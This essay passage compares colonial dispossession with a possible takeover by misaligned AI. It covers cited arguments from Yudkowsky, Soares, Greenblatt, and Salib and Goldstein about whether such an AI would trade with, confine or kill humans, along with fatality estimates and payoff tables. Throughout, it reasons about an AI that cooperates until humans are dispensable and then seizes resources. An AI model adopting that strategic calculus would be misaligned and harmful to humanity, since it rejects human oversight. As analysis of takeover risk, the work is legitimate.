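Peaceful behavior while an AI still needed human workers would be weak evidence of what it would do later. Governments in North America usually bought land from native nations that could fight and took it more cheaply from those that no longer could. A misaligned AI that planned ahead would similarly have reason to cooperate until machines could replace its human workers. High wages might speed up that replacement by making robots worth paying for, as they did for helicopters on Australian cattle stations.

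### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. The English economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 how this works. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns:

| Country | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | Time for 30 of each without trade | Time for 30 of each with trade |
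|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at making both goods. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, and Sylvania only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, which economists call a comparative advantage. If Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 buns, both countries end up with 30 of each. Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

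Ricardo's result compares trade with no trade, not with conquest, and it assumes that each country keeps its own land and workers either way. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If seizing Sylvania's fields would save it three hours, after subtracting the hours spent on the war, it would do better to seize them. Yudkowsky similarly says that Europeans in the Americas would not always have grown richer by trading peacefully, because Native Americans' labor "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

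Colonial history supports his claim, and the word "necessarily" matters because the outcome varied. In Georgia and Alabama, cotton land was worth more to settlers than anything the Cherokees or Creeks could sell them. Around Hudson Bay, English merchants earned more from native hunters' furs than they could have earned from the land without the hunters, and the two sides traded for generations. Comparative advantage was present in both places, but the value of the land to the people who could take it differed.

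### The argument about horses

Yudkowsky's other example is the horse. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at something after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. The number of horses in the United States fell from roughly 20 million in the 1910s to about 4.5 million by the end of the 1950s, and has since recovered to between 6 and 7 million. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the horses that remained after losing their economic use did so because some people like having them around. He thinks humans would be equally safe with an AI that enjoyed their company, but that nobody knows how to build one.

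In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) doubts that AI would replace humans as engines replaced horses. He argues that an engine beat a horse by about the same margin at every job, whereas AI will be far ahead of people at some jobs and only slightly ahead at others. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to produce more, and that they will own the AI systems and spend much of the income on things that other people make. Tabarrok admits that he could be wrong, for example if AI stopped getting smarter while robotics advanced quickly. In his worst case, fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence replace people in many jobs but add little to technological growth or incomes.

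One of his examples shows both the strength and the limit of the argument. Suppose a copy of an AI can do the work of 1,000 programmers or of two economists. Hiring a human economist then frees half a copy to do the work of 500 programmers. But the AI could get the same help by running another half a copy, so she is worth only what that would cost. If a whole copy costs 4 units of money a year in chips and electricity, she saves the AI 2. If she needs 3 to live, it has no reason to hire her. If chips are so scarce that a copy costs 40, she saves it 20 and is well worth hiring.

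A planter who wanted to replace native labor had to buy enslaved people or pay to bring workers from India, and the new arrivals had to survive and learn the work. By contrast, an AI could copy a trained AI worker as often as its chips and power supply allowed. Human wages would then depend less on people's productivity than on how scarce those chips were.

Tabarrok is right that new tools can make people more valuable to an employer, but this does not always help them. The cotton gin strengthened slavery by making enslaved people more valuable to planters. Adapting did not protect people's land either. When the Cherokees took up commercial farming and written law, Georgia became more eager to remove them. In Rhodesia and Kenya, African farmers adapted so well to new markets that settlers wanted laws to hold them back.

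His point about ownership holds only while humans remain in control. It is a good reason to expect that people could still find work in an economy they own, but it has little bearing on a misaligned AI that has taken over, because humans would no longer own the AI or decide how to spend what it produced.

### What it would cost to spare humans

The payoffs from the colonial comparison show what could take the place of labor. Removal yielded r − k and confinement φr − h, where r now stands for the value of all the resources people use, φ for the share the AI takes, and k and h for the costs of removal and confinement. An AI that does not use human labor gains nothing further from keeping people unless it places some value on their survival. Call that value w, whatever the reason for it. Keeping people is better than removing them when

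φr − h + w > r − k,

which is the same as

w + k − h > (1 − φ)r.

The right side is the value to the AI of what it leaves to humans. On the sheep frontier, where people were easy to confine, keeping them was the better choice even if nobody cared whether they lived. The Sioux were in a similar position until gold in the Black Hills raised r and the army lowered k by taking their guns and horses.

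A very powerful AI might be able to kill or confine people with almost no effort. If k and h are both zero, the condition becomes w > (1 − φ)r, so humans survive only if the AI values their survival more than the resources they use.

Those resources would be a tiny part of what such an AI could have. Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and could leave a gap for Earth. By leaving the gap, the AI would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks.

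Under this condition, the small size of Earth's share may not help humans. Suppose the AI can collect a billion units of sunlight, of which Earth's share is 0.45, and it values human survival as much as 0.1 units. It gains more by taking Earth's share too, even though it already has nearly a billion units. The AI's wealth helps humans only if extra sunlight is worth less to it once it has plenty, or if it sets aside a fixed share of its wealth for minor aims. Even a fixed share may not last. Western Australia's politicians abolished the 1 percent of revenue reserved for Aboriginal welfare once gold had made it a large sum.

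Soares adds another motive for killing. People who had built one superintelligent AI might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks destroying humanity would be easier than watching everyone closely enough to prevent this. The need for such surveillance raises h, the cost of confinement, in the payoff comparison. A commenter on his essay replied that even several AI guards per person would use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

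Another participant, named there only as Paul, objected that Soares never estimated how much an AI would gain by killing humans. He guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought the main drawback of sparing them would be a delay, probably closer to a month than a year, while the AI kept its industry from making Earth uninhabitable. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they do not believe in. An AI with equally mixed motives might spare humans for a similarly minor reason.

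Soares answered that his essay concerned an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but such an AI might prefer an improved imitation to existing people. He thought that making an AI care even a little about actual people, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it safe altogether.

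The two men therefore agree more than it first appears. A wholly indifferent AI has reason to take what humans need for even a tiny gain, but one that cares slightly about humans may let them live if that takes only a small share of its wealth. They disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to care even slightly, and no experiment has settled that.

Colonial history partly supports Paul. Governments that had no use for native workers still paid for reservations, partly because voters far from the frontier objected to massacres. But weak concern for people's lives often did little to protect them. Hundreds of Blackfeet starved in the 1880s, even though enough beef to feed them would have been cheap. An AI might likewise refuse Paul's month of delay, even though the delay would be a small loss.

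The colonial comparison is least reliable on moral concern because settlers and the people they conquered were all human. Missionaries could call killing a sin, officials could feel ashamed of it, and some settlers had children with native women. Native leaders could appeal to religious or legal principles that many settlers claimed to share. An AI trained on human writing may acquire some of the same values, or it may learn to describe them without acting on them. Shared humanity did not save the Yuki or most of the Herero, so moral concern can fail even among humans. Colonial history cannot show how strong that concern would be in an AI.

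Settlers also needed the same air, water and climate as the people they displaced. Their sheep fouled waterholes, but the settlers had no reason to make a whole country uninhabitable. Machines may not need a breathable atmosphere or cool oceans, so an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of building power plants and factories.

Paul thought that conflict among several AI systems was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A few days' delay to spare humans would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals, but in a war it might decide which system gets most of the resources. Soares expected a single AI to win before a long contest could develop. Rivalry among France, Britain and Spain sometimes helped native peoples, because each power needed them as allies. Humans could gain in the same way only if they still had weapons, skills or property that one AI could use against another.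 Another participant noted that colonial powers constantly fought one another and still conquered the people around them.

### How many people might die

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on controlling dangerous AI, has tried to put numbers on these possibilities. Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that if misaligned AI seizes effectively all power, about half of the people then alive will die in expectation, and that the chance of extinction is about 25 percent. An expected loss of half does not mean that exactly half would die. It is an average over outcomes that range from almost no deaths to everyone's. He considers three causes:

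- Industrial expansion kills about 30 percent of people in expectation and has a 15 percent chance of causing extinction.
- An AI that actively wants to kill or forcibly transform people adds an 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction.
- If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, the takeover itself kills about 25 percent of people in expectation and has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

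Together these give roughly a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected death toll and brings it to about half of all people.

His estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on w. He thinks an AI has about an 85 percent chance of having at least a small motive to keep humans alive. It might care about them slightly, or it might expect another powerful being, such as an alien civilization, to reward it for sparing them. He also sees about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, be racing against rivals, or never get around to such a minor aim. This leaves about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

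A reader who accepted most of this reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 15 percent instead of 85 in Greenblatt's calculation cuts the chance that a small motive saves humanity from industrial expansion, from about 70 percent to about 12. The result therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about the motives of systems that do not yet exist. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

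His estimate of deaths during the takeover is better reasoned. An AI only slightly stronger than its opponents may need to kill many people to win or to keep its opponents from retaking power, while a far stronger one can spare people without risking its power. Failed takeover attempts by other AI systems might also kill many people. But killing people can work against an AI that still needs human allies.

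Colonial wars support the concern about this period. In 1904 German South West Africa needed Herero labor, but Trotha destroyed most of the Herero anyway. In California, volunteers and vigilantes killed native ranch workers whose employers wanted to keep them. If an AI behaved similarly, people could die before it worked out whether they were worth keeping. The parallel is imperfect because the killers in both places acted partly from fear, revenge or racial hatred. An AI may lack these motives, but it could still calculate that people were dangerous.

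Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to leave humans without power even if nobody dies. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them so much without their consent that they effectively become someone else. Boarding schools that took children from their families aimed for a milder form of such change.

### Property and contracts for AI

Some scholars hope to make peace more profitable for AI systems than a takeover. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that the law let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can.

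They think that current law puts humans and a misaligned AI in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Their illustration uses these payoffs, with the human payoff first:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

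If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment does not deter it, because it already expects humans to shut it down or change its goals.

A promise not to attack would also be worthless, since no court would survive an attack to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each such bargain is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 bargains each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would prefer to keep trading.

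They acknowledge that this works only if the trade has no foreseeable end. An AI that has already made 1,667 bargains keeps what it earned from them, so it then compares only the value of future trade with the value of an attack. If it expected to need humans for only another 100 bargains, it could gain 300 more from trade and still attack for 5,000 afterward. Contracts might then only postpone the attack until humans had little left to offer.

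The proposal depends on what humans could sell. At first they could sell the computers, power plants and land they own today. After that, they would have only their labor. Salib and Goldstein think human labor could remain useful for a long time if computer chips were the AI's scarcest resource. People do not need chips to live, so the AI could pay them in food or medicine to do work that would otherwise take up chips. If energy were scarcest, people would be competing with the AI for what they needed to survive. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

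An AI that was short of chips might find human labor useful, but it might also turn farmland over to chip factories and power plants. Making and running chips takes energy, minerals and space, and so does keeping people alive. Human labor would protect people only if it saved the AI more chips than the AI could make with the resources those people used.

The fur trade is good evidence that two groups with different aims can trade peacefully for generations, even without a common court. Fiji's leases suggest that humans could also rent resources to AI instead of selling them. But Fijians kept receiving rent because a government with authority over the planters protected their title to the land. If AI became stronger than any human government, humans might have no such protector.

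People could also lose their land through contracts, without being attacked. Choctaw leaders had sold land largely to pay debts to a trading firm. An AI that bargained much better than humans might acquire most of the world's property through lawful purchases and debts. The Cherokees held property, had a treaty and won in the Supreme Court, but the army still removed them.

Salib and Goldstein would limit the risk by denying AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves without oversight. This makes sense while humans are strong enough to enforce it. Humans can still write the laws under which AI first becomes powerful, an opportunity native nations never had with settlers. But once the balance of power has shifted, those laws may bind an AI no better than the Treaty of Medicine Lodge bound Congress.

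### Human owners who no longer need other people

People could lose their value as workers without any AI seizing power. The owners of AI companies, or the governments that control those companies, might still command the machines but no longer need most other people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could gradually lose influence as AI replaced them in the economy and the state. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Irwin, Wu and Barez that proposes a tax on the use of AI, applies the idea to public finance. Governments depend heavily on taxes on labor, which gives them a reason to keep their citizens productive. A government funded by revenue from AI would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

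Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists see in some oil-rich countries. Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to pay for public jobs and services while giving citizens little political power. Norway was a working democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Income that does not depend on workers therefore seems to weaken people's power over their rulers most where they already had little.

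Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on each purchase of AI output. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that charged $1 would owe the government 10 cents. This would replace some of the lost tax on wages, but it would also make the government more dependent on AI revenue without making it more dependent on its citizens. They therefore want such laws in place before governments lose the incentive to pass them. But in Esteban and colleagues' model of mass killing, a legal right to share income from natural resources can endanger people who produce little and cannot defend themselves.

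In the closest colonial cases, machines replaced workers on land that settlers already held. South African farmers evicted hundreds of thousands of labor tenants after buying tractors, and owners of northern Australian cattle stations dismissed many Aboriginal workers when wages rose and machines became available. These people lost homes, livestock and influence, but their former employers generally did not try to kill them. Pensions and public sympathy helped many of the Aboriginal workers survive. South African mines and factories still needed black workers, whose strikes later helped bring down apartheid.

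This comparison avoids one of the main weaknesses of the others, because the owners of AI would be human. They might have relatives and friends among the people they no longer employed, and many would share those people's religion or sense of right and wrong. So they seem more likely to neglect people or leave them powerless than to exterminate them. But if AI replaced workers everywhere at once, no other industry would need the displaced workers, and a strike would not hurt the owners.

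AI could also end rulers' dependence on soldiers. French conscripts in Algeria refused to follow the generals who attempted a coup in 1961, and Rhodesia's white government relied on black soldiers and policemen until white rule ended. A ruler with enough armed machines would not need soldiers or policemen, provided the machines obeyed him.
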